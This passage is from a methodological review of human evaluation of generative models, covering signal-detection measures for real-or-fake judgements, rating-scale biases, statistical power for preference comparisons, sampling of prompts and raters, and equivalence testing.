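The formulas above hold exactly only if real and fake images produce equally variable impressions, so *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls them "equal-variance" estimators. Impressions of generated images may well vary more, since some of these images are flawless and others show hands with six fingers. Suppose impressions of generated images have a standard deviation of 1.5, against 1 for photographs, and a mean 1.25 higher. A rater who calls 40% of photographs fake then gets a d′ of 0.92, and one who calls 20% of them fake gets 1.11, although both perceive the images in the same way. Researchers can check for unequal variance by collecting confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms change together as the cut-off moves.

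Pooling raters also lowers d′ if their criteria differ. The two raters in the table have average rates of 70% and 30%, which give 1.05 instead of 1.10. Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging is better, but it requires enough trials per person. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants classified 18 videos each as human-made or AI-generated. Their mean d′ was 0.66 and their mean c was 0.02, so the group had almost no overall bias. Individual values of c had a standard deviation of 0.41, but if half the videos were generated, chance alone would produce about 0.3.

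With so few trials, some people get every item of one kind right, and the z-score of 100% is infinite. The study therefore used a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. Nine hits out of nine become 9.5 out of 10, or 95%.

### HYPE and the experiment of Stein and colleagues

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) set out to replace improvised real-or-fake tests with a standard one taken from psychophysics. In the untimed version, 30 raters per generator each judged 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score was the percentage they got wrong. In the timed version, raters saw each image for between a tenth of a second and a second and learned after each response whether they were right. A staircase procedure found the shortest exposure at which they could still tell real from fake. Both versions ranked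 the face generators in the same order. The untimed version cost about $60 per generator and the timed version about $360.

To qualify, raters had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes in a separate test that used fakes from several generators. This requirement screens raters by criterion as well as sensitivity. A neutral rater with a d′ of 1.10 would get about 71% of each kind right and would normally pass. The suspicious and trusting raters, who are just as sensitive, would normally fail because each gets only 60% of one kind right.

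Zhou and colleagues published the errors on real and fake images separately, which makes it possible to estimate d′ and c. These are the results for four generators of small celebrity portraits, with d′ and c calculated from the pooled rates:

| Generator | Fakes called real | Photographs called fake | HYPE score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% | −0.04 | +0.29 |
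| ProGAN | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| BEGAN | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 2.63 | −0.22 |
| WGAN-GP | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.68 | −0.28 |

Raters judged StyleGAN's images to be real 62% of the time and photographs to be real 61% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart and tended to answer "real" for both.

The photographs came from the same collection in every test, yet raters called 6% of them fake when they were mixed with WGAN-GP's images and 39% when they were mixed with StyleGAN's. Zhou and colleagues found this counterintuitive and attributed it to confusion. A shift in the raters' criterion explains it more precisely. The instructions said that half the images were fake, so raters who found few obvious fakes had to accept weaker evidence and call some photographs fake. Zhou and colleagues disclosed the proportion because workers on the recruiting platform could have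 learned it from one another on forums, leaving some raters informed and others not.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, used HYPE as a template for a much larger experiment, with 41 generators, 1,036 participants and 207,000 responses. They also told participants that exactly half the images were real. Each person did 40 practice trials and 200 test trials on one generator, and saw the correct answer after every response. The researchers dropped HYPE's qualification test because it mixed images from all the models under study, so adding a generator later would have changed the test.

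Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, had the highest human error rates on three of the four image collections. FID, a widely used automatic metric, often ranked older kinds of generator above them. A criterion shift is unlikely to explain this result, because Stein and colleagues used the averaged error rate and the share of "real" answers stayed between 47% and 55% for every generator.

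Even a small criterion shift can reverse a close comparison if the researcher looks only at fakes. In the face tests, 20.3% of the images from the generator Unleashing Transformers passed as real, compared with 16.1% for StyleSwin. But participants who judged StyleSwin were more suspicious and rejected more real photographs. Averaging the error rates for fakes and photographs gives 17.3% for Unleashing Transformers and 18.0% for StyleSwin, which puts StyleSwin slightly ahead. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so the data do not show which generator is better.

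Stein and colleagues gave participants feedback to make them as accurate as possible. They answered the objection that participants would keep learning during the test by citing preliminary experiments in which error rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves. This is good evidence that sensitivity was stable but weak evidence that the criterion was, because a participant's hit and false-alarm rates could fall from 80% and 40% in the first half to 60% and 20% in the second while the error rate stayed at 30%.

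### What moves the criterion

The share of fakes that people expect strongly influences their criterion. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, tested how well people detect deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a face. When half the videos were fake, participants caught 73% of the fakes. When only a fifth were fake, another group caught 55%. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the criterion rose. Blurring the videos also lowered the hit rate, to 66%, but here sensitivity fell and the criterion did not change significantly. The hit rate alone could not have shown whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed.

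Some shift of this kind is rational. When a fifth of the videos are fake, an observer with the original d′ of 1.29 would make the fewest errors by raising c from 0 to about 1.07. The fall in hits implies that participants raised c to about 0.5, roughly half as far.

The direction of the criterion shift is harder to predict in other tasks. Observers usually become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes experiments with the opposite result, and explains that feedback after each trial can determine which way the criterion moves. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reported fractures more readily when fractures were common, while novices reported them more readily when they were rare. Sensitivity did not vary with prevalence. Evaluators therefore can't use a standard adjustment to correct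 for an unusual share of fakes, and it is safer to show equal numbers of real and fake items and tell every rater that the numbers are equal.

Advice can shift the criterion too. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants who received tips on spotting generated faces did better on fakes and worse on real faces, apparently because they called more faces of both kinds fake. Better training can avoid most of this shift. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session with 50 generated images and seven real ones, which contained ordinary flaws such as compression marks to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is fake. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the 0.12 fall in c was not statistically significant.

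Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, separated the two effects of training more fully. Untrained people recruited online caught 31% of generated faces, with a c of 0.34. A separate group, who first spent about five minutes looking at typical flaws and doing ten practice trials with feedback, caught 51%, with a c of almost exactly zero. Their sensitivity (d′) was also higher, at −0.07 compared with −0.49 for the untrained group. A negative d′ means that the generated faces looked more real than the photographs. According to the formulas, the change in criterion alone would account for about three-fifths of the rise in hits.

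### Single-image tests under the name 2AFC

Gray and colleagues also ran a true two-alternative forced choice, in which people saw a real and a generated face side by side and picked the generated one. Training raised accuracy from 42% to 48%, whereas it raised the single-image hit rate by 20 points. As with the flashes of light, a general readiness to say "fake" doesn't affect which of the two a person picks.

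Several real-or-fake studies use the name 2AFC for trials with one stimulus and two response buttons. Stein and colleagues do this, as do Josephs and colleagues for single videos, and *Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026), a short Eurographics paper, does the same. Its 20 participants each saw 1,440 faces, one at a time for about a third of a second, and pressed one arrow key for "real" and another for "fake". This is a single-stimulus task, so the participant's criterion affects every answer.

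The 2AFC label may lead readers to assume that these studies did not need to measure the criterion, since 2AFC largely removes it. It may also lead them to use the wrong formula for d′. For an unbiased observer, 70% correct means a d′ of 1.05 with single images and 0.74 in 2AFC, so applying the 2AFC formula to single-image results gives a figure about 30% too low.

Nierula and colleagues report the share of faces that participants called real, but not d′ or c, and participants differed widely in how often they said "real". In their regression, the variance between participants is 0.98 on the log-odds scale. If a typical participant calls a certain face real half the time, someone one standard deviation more inclined to say "real" would do so about 73% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less inclined about 27%. The absolute acceptance rates would probably differ with another 20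 people, but the comparisons between kinds of image are more reliable because each participant saw every kind in one session. On average, participants called the best generated faces real more often than the actual photographs.

### Signal detection and the Turing test

In a Turing test, an interrogator tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) turned this into a two-interval forced choice. The interrogator read a short story about an event such as a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct explanations of it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half the interrogators had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's, with the order balanced. More than 3,800 people made one judgement each. The GPT models also served as interrogators, each judging answers from its own generation.

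| Interrogator and source of the AI answers | d′ when asked to find the AI | d′ when asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|
| People, judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People, judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, judging GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5, judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People still identified GPT-5's answers more often than chance, but much less accurately than GPT-4's. Here the criterion c measures a preference for the first or second answer, and people showed no clear preference in the GPT-4 tests.

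Judges should find it equally hard to pick out the AI's answer and the human's, because identifying one identifies the other. Asking both questions revealed that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer for either one. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than people's, so this habit looked like skill when it was asked for the AI's answer but usually led it to the wrong choice when it was asked for the human's. Neither d′ nor c would have revealed the habit if every trial had asked the same question.

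Comparing these d′ values with those from other studies requires care, because Zhao and colleagues calculated them as z(H) − z(F), without the division by √2 that the standard model requires to put a two-interval task on the same scale as a single-stimulus one. Dividing by √2 reduces 1.36 to 0.96 and 0.27 to 0.19. They also calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, with only four judgements per order. With their correction for perfect scores, the maximum possible d′ is 2.56, for eight correct judgements out of eight, and GPT-5's values are close to this maximum.

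Two sets of answers can differ even when d′ is low. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People still relied heavily on length, which had been a good clue to GPT-4 but no longer worked. When the task was to find the AI, participants who often used chatbots did better. Human sensitivity to GPT-5 may therefore rise as people get used to its style, even if the model stays the same.

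### Cut-offs on a rating scale

A five-point scale has four cut-offs instead of one. Suppose a listener's impressions of a speech system average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the listener's cut-offs are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The system's average rating is 3.5. If the listener becomes more demanding and every cut-off moves up by 1, the average falls to 2.5, although the speech sounds the same.

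Some of these differences are easy to correct. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) describes how to estimate each rater's leniency by comparing their ratings with other people's ratings of the same recordings, and then subtract it. This makes ratings from different people in one study more comparable, but it can't detect a change that affects the whole panel.

The quality of the other items in a test can shift raters' criteria. Speech researchers usually report a mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with a test of 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems with some natural speech. They then ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear,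 so the weakest systems in each new test scored lower than they had in the original. One system scored 0.89 points lower in the test of the top 23 and 1.28 points lower in the test of the top 11.

Part of any such drop could be regression to the mean, since systems chosen for high scores were probably rated a little too high by chance. But the original test had about 300 ratings per system, so chance can explain only a small part of a 1.28-point drop. Listeners still gave mostly high scores in the test of the top 11, so they kept some absolute standard rather than spreading their scores across the whole scale.

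The narrower tests were better at separating good systems. Among the top 11, the original test showed two statistically significant differences, and the new test of those 11 showed 25. Leaving out weak systems therefore helps researchers rank strong ones, but they can't then compare the scores with those from another test. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a well-known system that scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, but better rivals may have contributed to the fall. Zouhar and colleagues found a mild form of the same problem, as translations scored slightly lower beside stronger ones.

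Cut-offs can also drift during a session. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found no sign of this when people rated chatbot responses to 20 prompts on a 100-point slider. Participants got faster over time, but their average ratings stayed level. Longer sessions could still produce drift, and individual drifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Repeating a few items at the start and end of a session would reveal both.

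### What a criterion means for preferences

When people compare two outputs for preference, neither output is the signal, so there are no hits or false alarms from which to calculate c. Forced choice also cancels a rater's general leniency, because it applies to both outputs. The remaining cut-offs determine how much the rater favors one side and when they call a tie.

Broukhim and colleagues tried to measure the tie cut-off directly. Participants read or listened to two responses, rated each one, and then chose a winner or declared a tie. When they chose a winner, their two ratings differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. The researchers conclude that listeners need a smaller difference than readers to choose a winner. But these averages include every trial with a winner, however large the difference, so the text average could also be higher because responses seem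 to differ more in text. When participants declared a tie, their ratings differed by only three to four points in both formats. A better estimate of the cut-off would be the rating difference at which people are equally likely to declare a tie or choose a winner.

Raters may also differ in how serious a fault must be before they vote against an output. One person may reject a friendly answer because of a wrong date, while another notices the mistake and chooses the answer anyway. Forced choice does not remove this difference, because only one of the outputs contains the fault. A researcher could measure this difference by adding errors of known size to one of two otherwise identical answers.

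Information about the source can similarly bias choices in one direction. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants chose which of two story passages better matched a literary style. They chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with reversed labels. Averaging the two labelled conditions removes most of this bias, giving 54.7%, close to the result without labels. Swapping the passages' positions would not remove it, because the label moves with the passage. Hiding the source is simpler than swapping labels and avoids deceiving participants.

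## How many judgements, prompts and raters are needed

A study that balances left and right positions and hides the sources of the outputs can still fail because it is too small. The number of judgements it needs depends mainly on the preference margin and rises steeply as the margin shrinks. A large total can also mislead, because thousands of judgements may come from only a few prompts or raters.

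### The power formula

Suppose raters choose model A over model B with probability p = 0.5 + δ, and a researcher collects n independent judgements with no ties. The standard error of the observed win rate, which is its standard deviation across repeated studies of this kind, is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.5/√n when p is close to one half.

A test at the 5% significance level reports a difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed win rate would fall short of the cut-off half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 90% power, the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger:

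δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n.

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²,

where α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and each z is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it.

| True win rate | Preference margin (δ) | Lead in Elo points | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 14 | 4,906 | 6,568 |
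| 55% | 0.05 | 35 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 70 | 197 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 147 | 50 | 66 |

Halving the margin between two models quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. In mid-November 2026, first place led second on Arena by seven points, a difference that would take about 26,000 direct votes between the two models to detect.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 100 judgements and a true win rate of 55%, the power is about 17%. The observed win rate must reach about 60% to be significant, so a study that finds A significantly better will report at least double the true margin. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a guide for psychologists, also warns that underpowered studies usually miss a true effect, and that when they detect one, it looks considerably larger than it is.

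### Margins in real preference data

Wilson Lee applied the formula to several public data sets in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (January 2026). Among the Chatbot Arena pairs he examined, 34 had at least 200 decisive votes. Six of these had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, and detecting a margin of that size with 90% power takes about 500 judgements. MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with structured tasks, had 15 well-sampled pairs. Three had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median was 0.037, which takes about 1,900 judgements to detect with the same power.

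In Lee's Arena data, the median margin over all 34 pairs was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which 26 judgements would be enough to detect. A quarter of the pairs had margins below 0.190 and a tenth had margins below 0.082. The last figure is uncertain with so few pairs. Its 95% interval runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which also covers the 0.133 in his separate analysis of ties. Lee concludes in his abstract that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgements than researchers typically collect. His Arena figures show this problem for the closest pairs rather than for most pairs, but the closest pairs are often the ones a developer cares about, such as a model and its next version.

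He found small margins in images and computer code too:

| Data set | Comparisons with a margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin among these | Judgements needed, by the formula | Judgements needed, as Lee states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 6 of 34 (18%) | 0.072 | 507 | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.037 | 1,919 | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 710 of 5,016 (14%) | 0.045 | 1,297 | about 1,600 |
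| BigCodeArena (code) | 27 of 66 (41%) | 0.049 | 1,094 | 1,364 |

The stated numbers for the last two data sets are about a quarter higher than the formula gives. His numbers for the different treatments of ties are also about a quarter higher, but the ratios between them are unaffected.

A more serious problem is that the image and code figures include comparisons with as few as ten judgements, which are too few to tell whether a margin is small. If one model's true win rate is 70%, the observed margin after ten votes will be 0.10 or less about a third of the time. If the models are exactly equal, it will exceed 0.10 about a third of the time. The Arena pairs had at least 200 votes each, so the 41% for code is not comparable with the 18% for Arena, although Lee takes the difference as a sign that code is intrinsically hard to judge.

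He advises running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and putting the observed margin into the formula, but that margin is subject to the same noise. In his example, A wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a study of about 730 judgements, but the 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%. If the true figure is 70%, 66 judgements are enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. A pilot can reveal a huge difference, but for anything closer it is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would matter to the decision.

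### Shifting judgements between prompts

Lee analysed when researchers with a fixed budget can save judgements by concentrating on the most revealing prompts. The evidence that one judgement provides against a 50% win rate is roughly proportional to the square of the margin, δ, so one judgement on a type of prompt with a margin of 0.20 provides about as much evidence as 16 on a type with a margin of 0.05.

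His main theorem concerns a researcher who divides prompts into types, such as coding and poetry, and decides how many judgements to collect for each. In the worst case, the entire difference between the models lies in the type with the fewest judgements relative to how common it is. The best protection is to sample each type in proportion to its frequency. No other scheme, even one that adapts to early votes, can improve on its worst-case performance by more than a constant factor.

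Lee concludes that allocating votes cleverly cannot fix an evaluation in which the difference is spread thinly over many types of prompt. If every type is about equally informative, moving votes between types gains nothing. If a few types contain most of the difference, it can help to collect votes in two stages, first a few on every type and then the rest on the types with the largest observed margins.

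He tried this by resampling existing human votes. On Arena, the two-stage scheme did not raise power on average. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate. The gain was 17.5 percentage points for one pair and zero for most.

Selecting prompts in a two-stage study also changes what the win rate measures. If the study keeps only coding prompts because the models differ most on those, the win rate applies to coding prompts and not to people's requests in general.

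### Prompts as a sample

The power formula assumes independent judgements. Judgements of the same prompt are not independent if A is better at some prompts than at others. Suppose A and B are level overall, but A's win rate varies between prompts with a variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. A single vote on a random prompt has a variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.15 for everything else, such as differences between raters and their inconsistency. With P prompts and N judgements spread evenly over them,

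standard error = √(0.10/P + 0.15/N).

If raters judge 500 prompts once each, the standard error is 0.022. If they judge 50 prompts ten times each, the total is still 500 judgements, but the standard error is 0.048. The second study is only as precise as one with 109 prompts judged once each. More judgements of the same 50 prompts could not bring its standard error below 0.045.

This calculation applies to conclusions about prompts in general. For conclusions about those 50 prompts alone, the first term drops out and the standard error is 0.017. If every rater sees the same pair of outputs for each prompt, the prompt term also includes random variation in the models' outputs.

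The more prompts really vary, the less each repeated vote on the same prompt adds. At the level of variation assumed here, ten votes on one prompt are worth about 2.2 votes on separate prompts. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found much less variation when seven annotators each judged the same 20 pairs of stories. Only 3% of the variance in overall preference came from the pairs, so seven votes on one pair were worth about six on separate pairs.

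Lee argues that prompts vary less in MT-Bench than in Arena, and that this makes differences between models easier to detect. For pairs of models in both data sets, he calculated the first model's win rate against the second on each prompt, and then the variance of those win rates. The median variance was 0.102 for Arena and 0.066 for MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.5.

The comparison does not support the claim, because over 99.9% of the prompts for a given Arena pair had only one vote. The "win rate" on such a prompt is either 0 or 1, so the variance between prompts includes all the noise in individual judgements. Lee's table lists the noise within Arena prompts separately as 0.000, but this noise cannot be estimated from one vote per prompt. In MT-Bench, several people judged each question, and averaging their votes removes part of the noise.

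The number of votes per prompt could explain the whole gap. Suppose both data sets have a true prompt variance of 0.048 and a judgement variance of 0.054. With one vote per prompt, the observed variance would be 0.048 + 0.054 = 0.102. With three votes per prompt, it would be 0.048 + 0.054/3 = 0.066. These match the published values. Curated prompts may still vary less, but testing this would require several votes on each of a sample of Arena prompts.

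MT-Bench's margins do not clearly support the claim either. Lee describes them as larger than Arena's, and a comparison at equal numbers of judgements suggests the same, but the median margin he reports is smaller for MT-Bench (0.285) than for Arena (0.321).

Single votes also undermine his check for dependence. He compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found a median ratio of 1.000, which is expected when nearly every prompt has only one vote. The check also ignores correlation between votes from the same person. Bakshi and colleagues found a variance ratio of 1.71 in Arena votes. If that came entirely from dependence between votes, it would raise the number of votes needed to detect a 55% win rate from 1,051 to about 1,800.

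### One rating per prompt or many

For estimating an average, new prompts are usually a better use of the budget than additional ratings of the same outputs. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, and three translators had rated each document. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often the significant differences in one study had the same direction in another.

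Rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice. Rankings were also more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, since a harsh translator then affects all systems equally. Riley and colleagues caution that other tasks may have different sources of noise.

Two other studies recommend the opposite when the aim is to measure how closely a model's answers match the spread of human opinion on each item, for instance whether half of people find a comment offensive. A single rating per item can't show that spread. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be the better use of a fixed budget. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*,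 reached a similar conclusion for measures that depend on the whole distribution of ratings. An evaluator who wants only an average win rate can follow Riley and colleagues, but finding out which prompts divide people requires repeated judgements.

### Raters as a sample

People differ in taste, so raters are a sample too. Suppose each rater has a personal win rate for A, and these vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or a variance of 0.01. Taking this out of the residual leaves

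standard error = √(0.10/P + 0.01/R + 0.14/N),

where R is the number of raters and each does an equal share. The table shows five ways to collect 500 judgements.

| Prompts | Raters | Judgements per rater | Standard error | Win rate detectable with 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 0.022 | 57% |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 0.026 | 58% |
| 500 | 10 | 50 | 0.038 | 62% |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 0.050 | 66% |
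| 50 | 10 | 50 | 0.057 | 69% |

Going from 500 raters to 50 increases the standard error only slightly, but going from 50 to five nearly doubles it. The figures for small panels understate the uncertainty, because the researcher would have to estimate the variation between raters from only five or ten people. With five raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.045 however many prompts they judge. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a similar limit for training reward models. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains even if each one judges infinitely many examples.

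Real panels can vary more than this. In the study of stories, annotators varied more than pairs did in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question. The estimated variation between pairs was zero in six of the 18, though 20 pairs are too few to measure it well.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between the models for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one annotator was left out and last when another was. By the study's calculation, a three-person panel would not reach the usual standard of reliability however many sentences it rated, but 27 annotators would reach it with the same 290 sentences.

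The figure of 27 is rough, because three people give a very poor estimate of how much people vary. Some of the variation also comes from differences in how lenient the annotators are, which cancel out if every annotator rates every model. The changes in which model won are better evidence that the annotators disagreed about the models themselves.

Ignoring which rater gave each rating makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita and colleagues used data in which the same people had rated many items to simulate comparisons between an ideal model and one with 30% of its answers scrambled. In one data set, 123 people had each rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) for a comparison of accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation. It rose to 0.045 when the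 same raters judged all the conversations.

The effect was larger for a set of social media comments that small groups of people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept the batches together, four of the eight measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 for a significant result. The researchers tried only a few study sizes, so the fivefold increase is approximate. The increase is still a good reason to record who cast each vote, because the calculation requires rater identifiers.

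A researcher can estimate all three sources of variation by fitting a mixed-effects logistic regression, as the story study did. The model adds a random term for each prompt and each rater to the log-odds of choosing A. Fitting it requires some prompts judged by several raters and some raters who judge several prompts. A practical plan is to collect one vote on most prompts and several votes on a random subset.

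### A few observers or a crowd

A panel of three would be quite normal in vision science, where a typical experiment has a few observers who each do thousands of trials. Crowdsourced evaluations tend to use many raters who each make only a few judgements. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends the vision-science design against psychologists who distrust any study with few participants.

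Advocates of testing a few observers intensively argue that each observer is a complete replication of the experiment. If three people each do enough trials to establish an effect on their own, the experimenter has found it three times. Fechner made most of his measurements on himself, and his results have lasted well over a century. An average over many people can also fail to describe any of them. For example, if learners each master a task suddenly but at different times, their average score rises smoothly, as if they had learned gradually.

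Smith and Little attribute the success of designs with few observers to the way vision scientists run experiments. These scientists measure precise quantities, such as the faintest contrast a person can detect, and compare them with exact mathematical predictions. They use practised observers and often adjust the stimuli until everyone performs equally well in a baseline condition, so observers usually differ little from one another. Smith and Little accept that questions about populations need more people, and describe designs with few and many observers as ends of a continuum.

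The two designs have very different strengths in the running example. Suppose three raters each do 2,000 trials on separate prompts. The standard error of A's win rate for each rater is about 0.011, so the study would probably detect a rater's preference of 54% to 46%. But if win rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the estimated population average is about 0.058. Even if all three raters prefer A, most people might not. If only 37% of the population preferred A, three randomly chosen people would all prefer it about one time in 20.

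With 2,000 raters and three trials each, the standard error for the average person falls to about 0.007. But researchers can learn almost nothing about any individual from three trials, so they can't tell whether people differ. The result also applies only to people like those in the sample, such as workers on one recruiting platform.

A few trained observers can test whether people see a compression flaw or hear a faint hiss, because eyesight and hearing are fairly similar from person to person. Studies of preference need more raters because the evaluator also wants to know how much people differ. Time also limits how many judgements each rater can make. A trial with a flash of light takes seconds, but if comparing long answers takes two minutes, 2,000 trials would take one rater about 67 hours. An intermediate design, such as 50 raters with 40 prompts each, gives a good estimate of the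 average preference and at least a rough estimate of how much people differ.

### Early rules for image generators

Many papers on image generators still tested fewer than 100 images per model when researchers began looking for workable sample sizes. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate images from four generators for 1,000 captions. Three workers scored each image from 1 to 5 on realism and on how well it matched the caption. The researchers then drew smaller random sets of captions, 500 times for each size, and recalculated the average scores.

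With small sets of prompts, the ranking of the models often changed by chance. Otani and colleagues concluded that consistent results with these four models required more than 100 prompts, although elsewhere in the paper they say a stable ranking requires more than 500. Both figures depend on the gaps between the models' average realism scores, which were large here (1.77, 2.19, 2.56 and 3.09 on a five-point scale). Models half as far apart would need about four times as many prompts.

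To examine the number of raters separately, they collected 60 ratings for each of 13 real photographs and 13 images that Stable Diffusion had generated from the same captions. When they sampled only a few of the 60 ratings per image, the generated images sometimes appeared to match the captions better than the photographs did. This test isolates the noise from raters, but because it used 13 fixed captions, it can't show how the result would change with other prompts.

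In *ImagenHub*, Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) chose three raters per model for efficiency, after a small test in which adding raters didn't change the mean score and seemed to reduce agreement. Ten people rated 15 images from the generator Midjourney. The mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed close to 0.70 with three raters or ten. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, fell from about 0.70 with three raters to 0.64 with ten.

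This reasoning is flawed because alpha measures how well individual raters agree, not how precise their average is. Lower agreement among ten raters suggests that the first three happened to be unusually similar, which is a reason to use more raters. If raters are a random sample, going from three to ten cuts their contribution to the standard error of the mean by 45%. A stable mean for one model also doesn't show that three raters are enough to tell two models apart. In the main results, DALL-E 3 scored 0.76 and Midjourney 0.73, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07, so three raters could not establish which was better.

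### Showing that two models are equally good

Developers often want to show that a cheaper model is as good as an expensive one, but finding no significant difference in a small study does not show this. If model A wins 53 of 100 votes, the result is not significant, but the 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 43% to 63%, so either model could be clearly better. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, nothing is detectable if the evaluation is small enough. A developer who relied on non-significance would have an incentive to collect less data.

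An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses m, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the data rule out a difference as low as −m and, separately, one as high as +m. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m.

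*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) applies the test to listeners' ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini, with m set at 0.25 on a five-point scale. The average ratings differed by 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, which gives a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. This lies inside ±0.25, so the models count as equivalent, which means only that any difference between them is smaller than m. One model is probably still a little better, because zero is just outside the interval.

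The choice of m therefore needs justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. The second reason is weak, since averaging over many annotators can reveal differences much smaller than their disagreement. It would be better to base m on a practical consequence, such as how much quality users would give up for a model at half the price.

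The researcher also has to choose m before seeing the data. Otherwise, they can always find a margin just wide enough for the test to succeed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins found this way but calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out larger effects. One of its replications could exclude only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, and the study rightly treats that result as inconclusive.

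Equivalence tests need about as many judgements as tests for a difference of the same size. If the models are exactly equal, 90% power requires about 2.71/m² judgements, where m is the margin as a proportion, or 1,083 for a margin of five percentage points. If one model's true win rate is 52.5%, the same margin requires about 3,400, because the true rate is only 2.5 points below the 55% limit.

These numbers again assume independent votes. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for testing whether altered images look as real as unaltered ones, accounts for dependence between votes by fitting a mixed-effects model before the equivalence test, since each participant rates only a random selection of images. A small panel may make equivalence impossible to establish. With five raters who vary as much as those in the earlier table, the 90% interval would extend at least seven points on either side of the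 estimate, so no number of votes could show that two models are within five points of each other.

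## Rater consistency, lapses and unstable preferences

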